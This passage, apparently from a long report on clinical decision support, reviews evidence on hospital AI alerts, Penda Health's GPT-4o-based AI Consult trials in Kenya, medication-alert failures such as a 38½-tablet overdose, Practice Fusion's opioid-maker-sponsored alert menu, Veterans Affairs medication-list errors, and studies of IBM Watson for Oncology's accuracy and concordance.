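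The benefit was mainly in patients whose ECG the AI had classified as high risk, as expected if the warnings caused it. The warnings may have succeeded where the kidney alert failed because they gave physicians new information about patients who could still benefit from closer attention. That explanation fits Wilson's list, but the death rates alone cannot confirm it.

A trial at the University of Chicago went further by automatically sending a kidney specialist to patients with a high risk score for severe kidney injury. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* reports that the visits did not prevent a rise in creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood as kidney function falls. The trial had only 180 patients and could have missed a modest benefit. Its published report, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized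 Patients*, suggests that ward teams may have been less likely to follow the specialists' recommendations because the patients did not yet have kidney injury.

Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a more encouraging study by Nahass and colleagues. Their software automatically called the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. The team responded more often and fewer patients died, but other changes in care might explain this association. With automatic calls, the ward doctor no longer decides whether to call for help, but people still handle the treatment.

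### AI Consult in Kenya

The best evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the officer enters in the patient's record. It is a critiquing system, although some of its comments arrive before the officer has chosen a treatment.

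Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red interrupts her with an alert that she must view and acknowledge before she continues, but she can keep her original decision.

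Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when officers asked for it, but they used it in about 60% of visits.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed records from the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits) in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

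Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which sells access to the model, and ten worked at Penda. The physicians' ratings were independent but based on the written record, which the software was helping to improve. During the study, the share of AI-group visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to practise better. The officers may also have been learning what to write to avoid a red alert.

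### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with patients' health as its main outcome. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who did not know each patient's group phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of family physicians, also unaware of the group, then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death.

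Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not establish a benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

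The paper describes the tool as safe but cautions that the trial could not rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which includes almost a doubling of the odds. A trial able to detect modest differences in such rare events might need more than 100,000 patients.

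The physicians rated the AI group's notes more highly for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the software's suggestions into their notes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care need little treatment, so better decisions may have little effect on patients who would recover anyway.

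OpenAI had a smaller part in this trial. It gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult in the raw totals, but 23% lower after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but their counts of patients at each clinic suggest a likely reason. They randomised officers instead of patients, and the two groups ended up with very different mixes of clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's.

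An invented example with two clinics shows how this could reverse the result.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients go to clinic A, where failures are more common. Adjusting for the clinic largely removes this distortion. Adjusting for the officer can also change the result, because a few busy officers with unusual patients can dominate the raw totals.

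The trial's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

The adjusted result is the better guide to the tool's effect because it accounts for how the researchers assigned the officers. But it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, a gap that could matter because the groups differed by only eight failures.

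### Red alerts that officers did not follow

AI Consult could improve care only if officers acted on its advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The panel considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partially in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

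This is some of the strongest evidence of under-reliance from everyday care. The officers had to look at the advice, which was usually good, but in most cases they did not fully follow it. Under-reliance might also help explain why the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failure.

The figure of 71.6% needs some caution, though. At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been cases of partial adherence, because the officer followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases. An officer who orders the right drug but skips a suggested test may have done the most important part. The panel also worked from records, and an officer might have had a good reason that she did not write down, such as a patient who could not afford the test. Finally, the reviewers saw the AI's advice, which may have influenced their view of what the officer should have done.

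Advice can also be appropriate without mattering much to the patient. For example, Korom and colleagues designed the tool to give a red alert when vital signs had not been recorded. Recording them is important, but many of these patients would have recovered anyway. The trial did not measure how many treatment failures the officers could have prevented by following the alerts.

Penda's officers have also followed bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before Penda introduced the current version of the tool. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, yet 67 of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a follow-up review found that no patients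 were harmed as a result.

Penda could make red alerts harder to dismiss, for instance by requiring the officer to phone a senior colleague first. Good advice outnumbered unsafe advice by about 22 to 1 in the 2025 sample, which is a reason to do this. But officers would probably also follow more of the unsafe advice, and the calls could delay treatment, as they may have done in Philadelphia.

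## Investigated failures of medication decision support

Randomised trials can easily miss rare, severe errors, so most of what we know about them comes from investigations after they happen. An investigation can show how an error occurred and which safeguards failed to stop it. A single case, such as a patient swallowing 38½ tablets instead of one, can also disprove the claim that a doctor and a pharmacist will always stop a gross overdose. But investigators start from the failure, so they cannot say how often the same software worked well, or how often it failed without anyone noticing. They also cannot rerun the case with different advice on the screen, so their account of what a recommendation or an option list would have changed is always partly a guess.

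### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he was due a single dose of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, that evening. Instead, he took 38½ tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), but he survived.

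Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the hospital, attended the internal investigation and wrote a book, *The Digital Doctor*, around the case. In a review of the book, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, Salber (2015) traces the error to a pharmacist's request that the resident doctor change the dose in her original order to 160 mg, or one tablet. The order form accepted doses in milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the form was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The resulting 38½ tablets contain 6,160 mg, which implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg.

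In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter explains that the software alerted the doctor and then the pharmacist to the overdose, and that both clicked out of the alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* adds that colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts. A robot then processed the order in place of a pharmacist. The nurse, who was covering an unfamiliar ward, scanned the bar codes, and the scan confirmed the number of tablets.

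| Safeguard | What it checked | Why the dose went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's alert | Whether the dose was too high | The doctor dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's alert | Whether the dose was too high | The pharmacist dismissed it |
| Dispensing robot | The order itself | It filled the order as written |
| Bar-code scan | Whether the tablets matched the order | They did match |
| Nurse and patient | Whether the number seemed reasonable | The nurse had the scan, and the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills |

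The nurse later told Wachter that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills".

### Why so many checks failed

The hospital had less protection than it appeared to, because the robot and the scan could only catch departures from the order, and here the order was wrong. If the two alerts, the robot and the scan each stopped nine out of ten errors independently, only one error in 10,000 would reach a patient. With just the two alerts, one in 100 would. If the pharmacist dismissed an alert partly because the doctor had already accepted the dose, the rate would rise towards one in ten.

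The scan probably made things worse by giving the nurse a reason to set aside her own doubts. It correctly confirmed that the tablets matched the order, but she seems to have taken this as confirmation that the dose was safe.

The default also changed partway through. Nothing could happen until the doctor placed an order, but once she dismissed the alert, the order went ahead unless somebody stopped it. For the nurse, the system was more like the ten-minute countdown in the pneumonia example than an adviser waiting for the nurse's decision.

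A different order form would probably have prevented the overdose. If the software had recommended "one tablet (160 mg)", or had listed the usual doses in whole tablets, the doctor could not have entered the dose in the wrong unit. Either design looks better than an empty box for a number, but this case doesn't show which of the two is better. Software that calculated its recommendation from the wrong unit could still have recommended 38½ tablets.

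A hard stop is the other obvious remedy. A near-hard stop involving this same antibiotic delayed treatment for four patients in Philadelphia. A hard stop on extreme doses should be less likely to delay needed treatment, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to give the antibiotic with warfarin, but it is hard to think of a reason for 39 times the intended dose. A hospital could block only doses beyond any plausible use, at ten times the normal amount for example, and leave smaller excesses to ordinary alerts. That would have stopped this order, though not a threefold overdose. Cheng-Kai Kao, a hospital doctor in Chicago, told The Hospitalist that typical record systems lack even the tiered alerts that show pilots how serious a warning is.

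Wachter calls alert fatigue perhaps the clearest danger of computerisation to patients. The overdose is evidence that alert fatigue can contribute to a near-fatal error, but not that it is the clearest danger. According to AHRQ PSNet, few studies have counted the injuries that alert fatigue causes.

### A menu shaped by an opioid maker

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, took money to influence what its medical records software showed doctors. It gave them the software for free and earned part of its income from drug companies that sponsored alerts. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

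In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admitted that an opioid maker paid it nearly $1 million for alerts meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) identifies the maker as Purdue Pharma, whose leading product was OxyContin. OxyContin's label warned of a greater risk of overdose and death with extended-release opioids and reserved the drug for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not control.

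The alerts worked in three steps. First, the software encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. Finally, it prompted the doctor to write a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the document that set out the criminal charges, reproduces the menu. In alphabetical order of their original names, the choices were:

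- supplementary drugs, such as antispasmodics;
- biofeedback;
- education;
- nerve stimulation and other interventional treatment;
- non-opioid painkillers;
- physical or psychological therapy;
- opioids, either short-acting or extended-release;
- pain resolved;
- referral to a pain specialist;
- surgery.

This software "only offered options" in all three senses of framing. Its label was reassuring because, under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage use of Purdue's products. It displayed the options as an unranked list. Patients received opioids only after a doctor prescribed them.

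### How a list can favour one item

The two companies influenced the advice mainly through decisions that the doctor could not see. They first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped it. Purdue's staff asked for a menu of opioids and the treatments named in a medical journal article about preventing opioid abuse. The article included a warning that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. Purdue's marketers also helped choose the questionnaire, which, according to an internal Purdue document, could increase the use of extended-release opioids.

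The menu's alphabetical order looked impartial but was misleading in itself, because it put extended-release opioids, a treatment of last resort, on the same level as physiotherapy. In March 2016, four months before the alerts went live, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe an opioid, to start with an immediate-release one. Staff at both companies had read this guidance and left it out. The menu listed extended-release opioids for patients who had never taken an opioid and for patients whose pain was not severe.

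Doctors might have spotted the problem more easily if the alert had made a recommendation. If the software had told them to start an extended-release opioid for everyone with a pain score of 4, many would have noticed the conflict with the guidelines. Li and Zhou make a similar point, and Bloomberg's report, in BenefitsPRO's *Electronic health records company played a part in pushing opioids* (2020), described the alert as something that "would have looked innocuous enough" to doctors. The same Purdue document, a list of concerns from one of the company's doctors, included the line "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". A menu met that requirement, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

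An honest recommendation to try non-opioid treatment first would almost certainly have been safer than this list, and so would a list that gave the evidence and warnings for each item. The FDA's example of the depression program reflects the same concern. But a doctor who reads every warning still cannot tell who paid for the list. The settlement addressed sponsorship more directly by requiring an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion used it. The government also alleged kickbacks in 13 other sponsored-alert arrangements, but the company did not admit those allegations.

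### Did prescribing change?

The alerts appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors used this difference to estimate that there were tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The comparison on its own is weak evidence that the alerts increased prescribing, because they depended on pain scores and diagnoses, and doctors who saw many of them probably had more patients in pain.

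Li and Zhou made a better comparison. They used Medicare records to follow about 57,000 physicians. Of these, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the scheme began, and the rest worked in the same areas and specialties but used other software.

| Long-acting opioid claims per physician per year | Practice Fusion | Other software |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alerts | 16.2 | 17.5 |
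| 2016–2018, during the alerts | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, mostly after the alerts | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as the dangers of opioids became better known, but it fell less among Practice Fusion's users. After adjustment, they made 5.9% more claims than expected while the alerts ran, or about 0.8 extra claims per physician per year. Their claims for short-acting opioids, which the alerts did not target, did not rise.

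In the later period, the gap widened to 11.6%. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit, and they found similar results among physicians who had moved to a new place or employer and so had new patients. If they are right, removing bad advice does not quickly undo its effects. But the gap could also have widened after the advice was removed because the two groups were drifting apart for some other reason. Their similar trends before the alerts make that less likely but do not rule it out.

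Even if the alerts caused the whole difference, the list of options may have contributed little, because repeated questions about pain could have led doctors to treat it more aggressively whatever options followed. The case therefore does not isolate the effect of a list, but it does show that an unranked list can be part of a scheme to sell a dangerous drug. Lists can also steer doctors away from opioids, as the back pain alert did by naming several alternatives.

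The companies publicly presented a poster reporting that the share of care plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. That drop can mislead, because doctors who received the alerts also completed thousands more care plans each month. If the total number of plans rose by more than 64%, the number that included opioids rose even though the share fell. The poster did not include how many extended-release opioids doctors had prescribed.

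### Alerts that never appear

Doctors can question bad options that they are shown, but not an alert that silently fails to appear. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support, distinguishes mistakes encouraged by a screen's design, such as the mix-up over units, from faults in the software itself. It cites a 2016 study in which Wright and others concluded that such faults were widespread and that hospitals' checks were "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users".

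*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults at various health care organisations, all involving a medicine's route, meaning how it enters the body. Some faults produced inappropriate alerts, and others suppressed alerts that were needed. A common cause was software rules that included forms of a drug that do not act on the whole body.

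For example, suppose the pneumonia patient uses antibiotic eye drops, and the hospital's software reminds doctors when a patient with pneumonia has no antibiotic. If the rule counts eye drops as an antibiotic, no reminder appears. The same mistake in a rule about duplicate prescriptions would instead give the doctor a false warning when she ordered levofloxacin tablets.

The missing reminder can lead to an omission error because the screen looks the same whether the software found no problem or failed to check for one. The more reliable the reminders have been, the more reasonable it is for a doctor to assume that no reminder means no problem. The students in the flight simulation seem to have made the same assumption when their monitor gave no alert.

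Hospitals can look for such faults by tracking how often each alert appears. If an alert appears at random, with an average of *m* times in a given period, the chance that it will not appear in that period is e^(−*m*). An alert that normally appears 20 times a week has about two chances in a billion of being silent for a week, so a silent week almost certainly means that something has broken. An alert that normally appears once a month has a 37% chance of being silent for a month, and still a 5% chance of being silent for three months. Alerts for rare emergencies are therefore among the hardest to monitor, and they need regular tests with invented patients.

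Override records don't help find alerts that failed to appear, because nobody can override an alert they never saw. They are more useful for finding alerts that appear when they shouldn't. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding and correcting faulty interruptive alerts across a whole health system.

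The choice between an option list and a recommendation makes no difference when the software displays neither. A permanent line on the screen might help, such as "Antibiotic check: eye drops found, no reminder needed". A doctor who read this purely descriptive line could see the mistake, but she might stop reading it after a week.

### Wrong medication lists at Veterans Affairs

The software can also have sound rules but wrong information about the patient. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, has been replacing its records system with one from Oracle Health. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (March 2024) reports its investigation of the effects on prescribing.

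The danger arose when a patient moved between the two systems. At the time, five sites used the new software. Healthcare IT News' *OIG flags active medication list issues in VA EHR* explains that if a veteran was treated at one of these sites and then visited a hospital still using the old system, the record of the veteran's medicines there could be incorrect. The two systems shared information through a central store of health data, and the VA fixed a fault that had put inaccurate medication information into it. But according to FedScoop's *VA has 'unresolved' patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says*, neither Oracle nor the VA office in charge of the project tested whether medication and allergy data were accurate after the transfer.

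Such an error can stop a working alert from appearing. Suppose a clinic using the new system starts a veteran on warfarin, but the drug does not appear on the medication list at a hospital still on the old system. A doctor there orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The software can flag this dangerous combination, but it has no record of the warfarin, so it displays no warning. Stout (2024), in *Hearing Notes on "Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive"*, reports that the inspector general's office warned Congress of this kind of risk, that patients might receive drugs that were unsafe for them.

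Less directive software would not have protected these patients, because a summary, a list of options and a recommendation would all have used the same faulty record. As with an unrecorded allergy, the doctor's best way to catch the error was to ask the patient, though some patients cannot say which medicines they take.

Deputy inspector general Case (2024) told Congress that VA leaders knew in 2021 that staff were struggling with the new system's medication functions, yet installed it at four more medical centres. When it reached Columbus, Ohio, in April 2022, safety problems that the VA had already identified remained unresolved. These findings show that patients faced a known risk, but not how many were harmed. Such harm would be hard to count, because a doctor who never saw a warning has no reason to report that one was missing.

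## Watson for Oncology and other cancer treatment advisers

Practice Fusion's pain menu reflected the interests of the company that paid for it, while Watson for Oncology, the best-known cancer treatment adviser, reflected the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York under a 2012 deal. By 2018, 230 hospitals were using IBM's cancer and genetics products, according to a company statement quoted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018).

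IBM sold Watson for Oncology as support for oncologists. The software displayed several treatments at once, and a doctor had to prescribe a treatment before a patient received it. If those features were enough to make software safe, Watson's mistakes should have mattered little.

### What the doctor saw

Hospital staff entered the details of a case, such as the stage of the cancer, laboratory results and earlier treatment. The software then sorted possible treatments into three groups, which *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* defines as follows:

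- "recommended", for treatments with strong evidence behind them;
- "for consideration", for suitable alternatives that depend on the doctor's judgement;
- "not recommended", for treatments with contraindications or strong evidence against them.

The groups appeared in green, orange or yellow, and red. The software also supplied relevant studies and, once the doctor selected a treatment, showed its survival rate and side effects, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*. Watson's users saw all three kinds of advice together, while each physician in the sepsis experiment saw only one.

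The colours came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Reporters for the medical news site STAT watched three of them train the software on bladder cancer for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The doctors had to decide what to recommend for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, where there is little evidence for any option. One of them, Marisa Kollmeier, said that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence". They chose anyway, so a green label could mean that trials supported a treatment or that a few doctors in New York preferred it.

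Watson for Oncology looked for the studies it displayed separately, and they did not determine its recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but the supporting study was of patients whose cancer had. Kang could see that the evidence did not fit, but he could not find out why the software had chosen the drug. The FDA treats lists of drugs more leniently when doctors can review the studies behind them, and this safeguard fails if the studies are not the real basis for the list.

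### The 2017 slides

In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, presented two sets of slides on problems with Watson for Oncology. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018) revealed their contents. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

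Norden largely blamed the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the software on invented patients. They used 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. Some of the resulting advice differed from the national guidelines that most American oncologists use.

In one example from the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and should not be given to patients who are bleeding seriously.

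Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. It added that the tool was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. IBM told STAT that it had improved the software through 11 releases over the previous year. In a 2019 interview in The ASCO Post, *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*, IBM's Nathan Levitan said that the errors were isolated ones among tens of thousands of correct recommendations, and that IBM's checks had caught them before they reached a patient.

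Levitan also defended the invented cases, arguing that old hospital records would have taught the software old treatments, whereas specialists could write new cases to reflect current practice. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint that there were too few cases. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, and an oncologist considers many more than ten. A hundred or so invented patients will leave out most combinations, and severe bleeding alongside a new lung cancer could easily be one of them.

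It is unknown whether the software harmed anyone. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, but STAT had reported only that the slides did not mention any harm. Such harm would be hard to detect, because when a patient with advanced cancer dies after receiving a second-best drug, the death looks like any other death from cancer.

### Agreement with local doctors

Most research on Watson measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which the software and the doctors chose the same treatment. The doctors were usually a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients in total.

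| Cancer | Board chose a "recommended" treatment | Board chose a "recommended" or "for consideration" treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 61% | 89% |
| Colorectal | 55% | 85% |
| Lung | 36% | 80% |
| Stomach | 30% | 58% |
| All cancers | 53% | 82% |

The figures in the second column are much higher partly because a longer list is more likely to include the treatment the board chose. For colorectal cancer and for all cancers together, the second column also covers fewer patients than the first. A table in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* shows the same effect for another program, Lung Cancer Assistant. Its guideline-based advice exactly matched the recorded treatment in 57% of cases, or 79% when partial matches were included. In the seven of nine Watson studies that reported all the categories, the boards chose a treatment that the software marked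 "not recommended" in almost 10% of cases.

Agreement also varied between countries. IBM reported 83% at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, but 49% for certain stomach cancers at a South Korean hospital. A hospital in Copenhagen found agreement in about a third of cases and dropped the project. For breast cancer, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* gives a range from 23.2% to 93%, with less agreement for older patients and those whose cancer had spread.

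Many of the disagreements had little to do with which treatment was better. Watson recommended drugs that were not on sale in China or that South Korea's national insurance did not cover. It also left out two drugs that Chinese oncologists commonly use for lung cancer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that including them would have raised agreement in one Chinese study from 65.8% to 93.2%.

High agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose local doctors choose the right treatment for 80% of patients and the software agrees with them in 90% of cases. The software is right for only 70% of patients if the doctors are right in every disagreement, but for 90% if the software is right in every disagreement. The concordance rate is the same in both cases. Concordance also doesn't measure benefit. A program that always agreed with the doctors would score 100% without improving their choices.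 When the software agrees with the doctor, the patient gets the same treatment as before, so any benefit has to come mainly from the disagreements.

Norden made a similar criticism inside IBM, writing that the company's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The slides also included a warning that a rigorous study at that point could be "embarrassing at best". In public, Norden rejected the idea that IBM should have had to run a trial before selling Watson, comparing it to demanding a randomised trial of parachutes. We know that parachutes work because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, whereas Watson's advice competed with that of oncologists, who were often right without it.

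Two studies found that colorectal cancer patients lived longer if their treatment matched Watson's advice. But patients with advanced cancer were less likely to receive a matching treatment and more likely to die, so the studies don't show that the advice prolonged patients' lives. OncLive's *AI Will Converge With Physician-Directed Care* quotes a newspaper's conclusion that "no published research shows Watson improving patient outcomes", which is consistent with this evidence.

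### A blinded comparison in Bangkok

The most informative study examined whether Watson or the doctors were right when they disagreed. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired Watson's green options with the treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad had chosen without seeing those options. A panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital then judged each pair without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

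| Panel's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same treatment, so not reviewed | 166 |
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

If identical pairs are counted as acceptable, Watson's option was unacceptable in 24% of pairs and the doctors' choice in 15%. The gap came mostly from lung and colon cancer. For breast cancer, the two did about equally well.

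These counts are the inputs to the earlier model of joint accuracy. Following Watson would have replaced an acceptable treatment with an unacceptable one in 47 pairs and done the reverse in 19. To break even, doctors would have needed to be about two and a half times as willing to switch in the 19 as in the 47. A more forceful display would have done more harm than good if it had increased their willingness to switch equally in both groups. A less forceful display would have protected patients, but at this hospital, having no software would have protected them just as well.

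The comparison probably favours the doctors somewhat, because "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice and the panel worked there. On the other hand, several of the researchers worked for IBM, and the researchers had removed treatments that were unavailable in Thailand, which prevented one common kind of mistake by Watson. The 28 pairs in which neither treatment was acceptable show why agreement is a poor standard. For one patient with rectal cancer, the panel considered both treatments out of date. If the doctors and Watson had chosen the same outdated treatment, it would have counted as a success in the study.

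One rejected recommendation resembles the example in Norden's slides. Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a patient with advanced lung cancer, and the panel objected to the bleeding risk and the cost. The patient may not have been bleeding, and the panel accepted the same combination for someone else. But the advice was for a real patient, and it did no harm because the doctors had already chosen another treatment.

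### Doctors who changed their plans

A tumour board at Manipal hospital in Bangalore decided on treatment for 1,000 patients and then looked at Watson's advice. The board changed its decision in 136 cases, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues reported in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, presented in 2019. In 55% of these, the board's reason was that Watson had supplied recent evidence for a newer treatment.

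The researchers describe the changes as a 13.6% advantage, but this assumes that all of them were improvements. Only the board judged whether the changes were improvements, and no second board reconsidered the same cases without Watson. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because 92% agreement leaves only 80 disagreements, fewer than the number of changes. Either the board changed some plans that already agreed with Watson, or the 92% includes agreement reached after the changes.

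In an earlier breast cancer test at Manipal, the board changed 63% of the decisions on which it and Watson had disagreed, according to Targeted Oncology's *Computer Program Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*. It is unclear how much of that was due to Watson's advice, because reviewing a case a second time can change the plan by itself.

Less specialised doctors followed Watson much more readily than specialists did. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) gave New Jersey oncologists written breast cancer cases, first without the software and then with it. The display also included survival figures from a company called Cota for similar patients. Breast cancer specialists changed 6.4% of their decisions, and oncologists who normally treated other cancers changed about 39%.

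| Share of choices in each Watson category | Recommended | For consideration | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other oncologists, without Watson | 62.5% | 13.0% | 24.5% |
| Other oncologists, with Watson | 87.9% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| Breast cancer specialists, without Watson | 78.5% | 9.4% | 12.1% |

McNamara and colleagues, who included IBM and Cota staff, conclude that the software improved the non-specialists' decisions. But the study measured improvement by agreement with Watson, so a doctor who copied every option marked green would have scored perfectly. With Watson's help, the non-specialists agreed with it more often than the breast specialists had on their own. They may have needed the advice but followed it too closely. More than half of the specialists' disagreements with Watson came from seven patients, and the software's advice rarely changed the specialists' minds. For an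 85-year-old woman, for example, Watson recommended hormone treatment and all three specialists chose chemotherapy. A doctor without their experience would have had little basis for rejecting the option marked green.

UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had no oncologists. Its generalists followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad and whose company owned most of UB Songdo. At that rate, the list of options worked as a single recommendation, and the doctors' approval added little protection. The patients may still have been better off, because a green option that would be second-best in Bangkok could easily be better than the plan of a doctor with hardly any cancer training.

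### Disagreement in front of the patient

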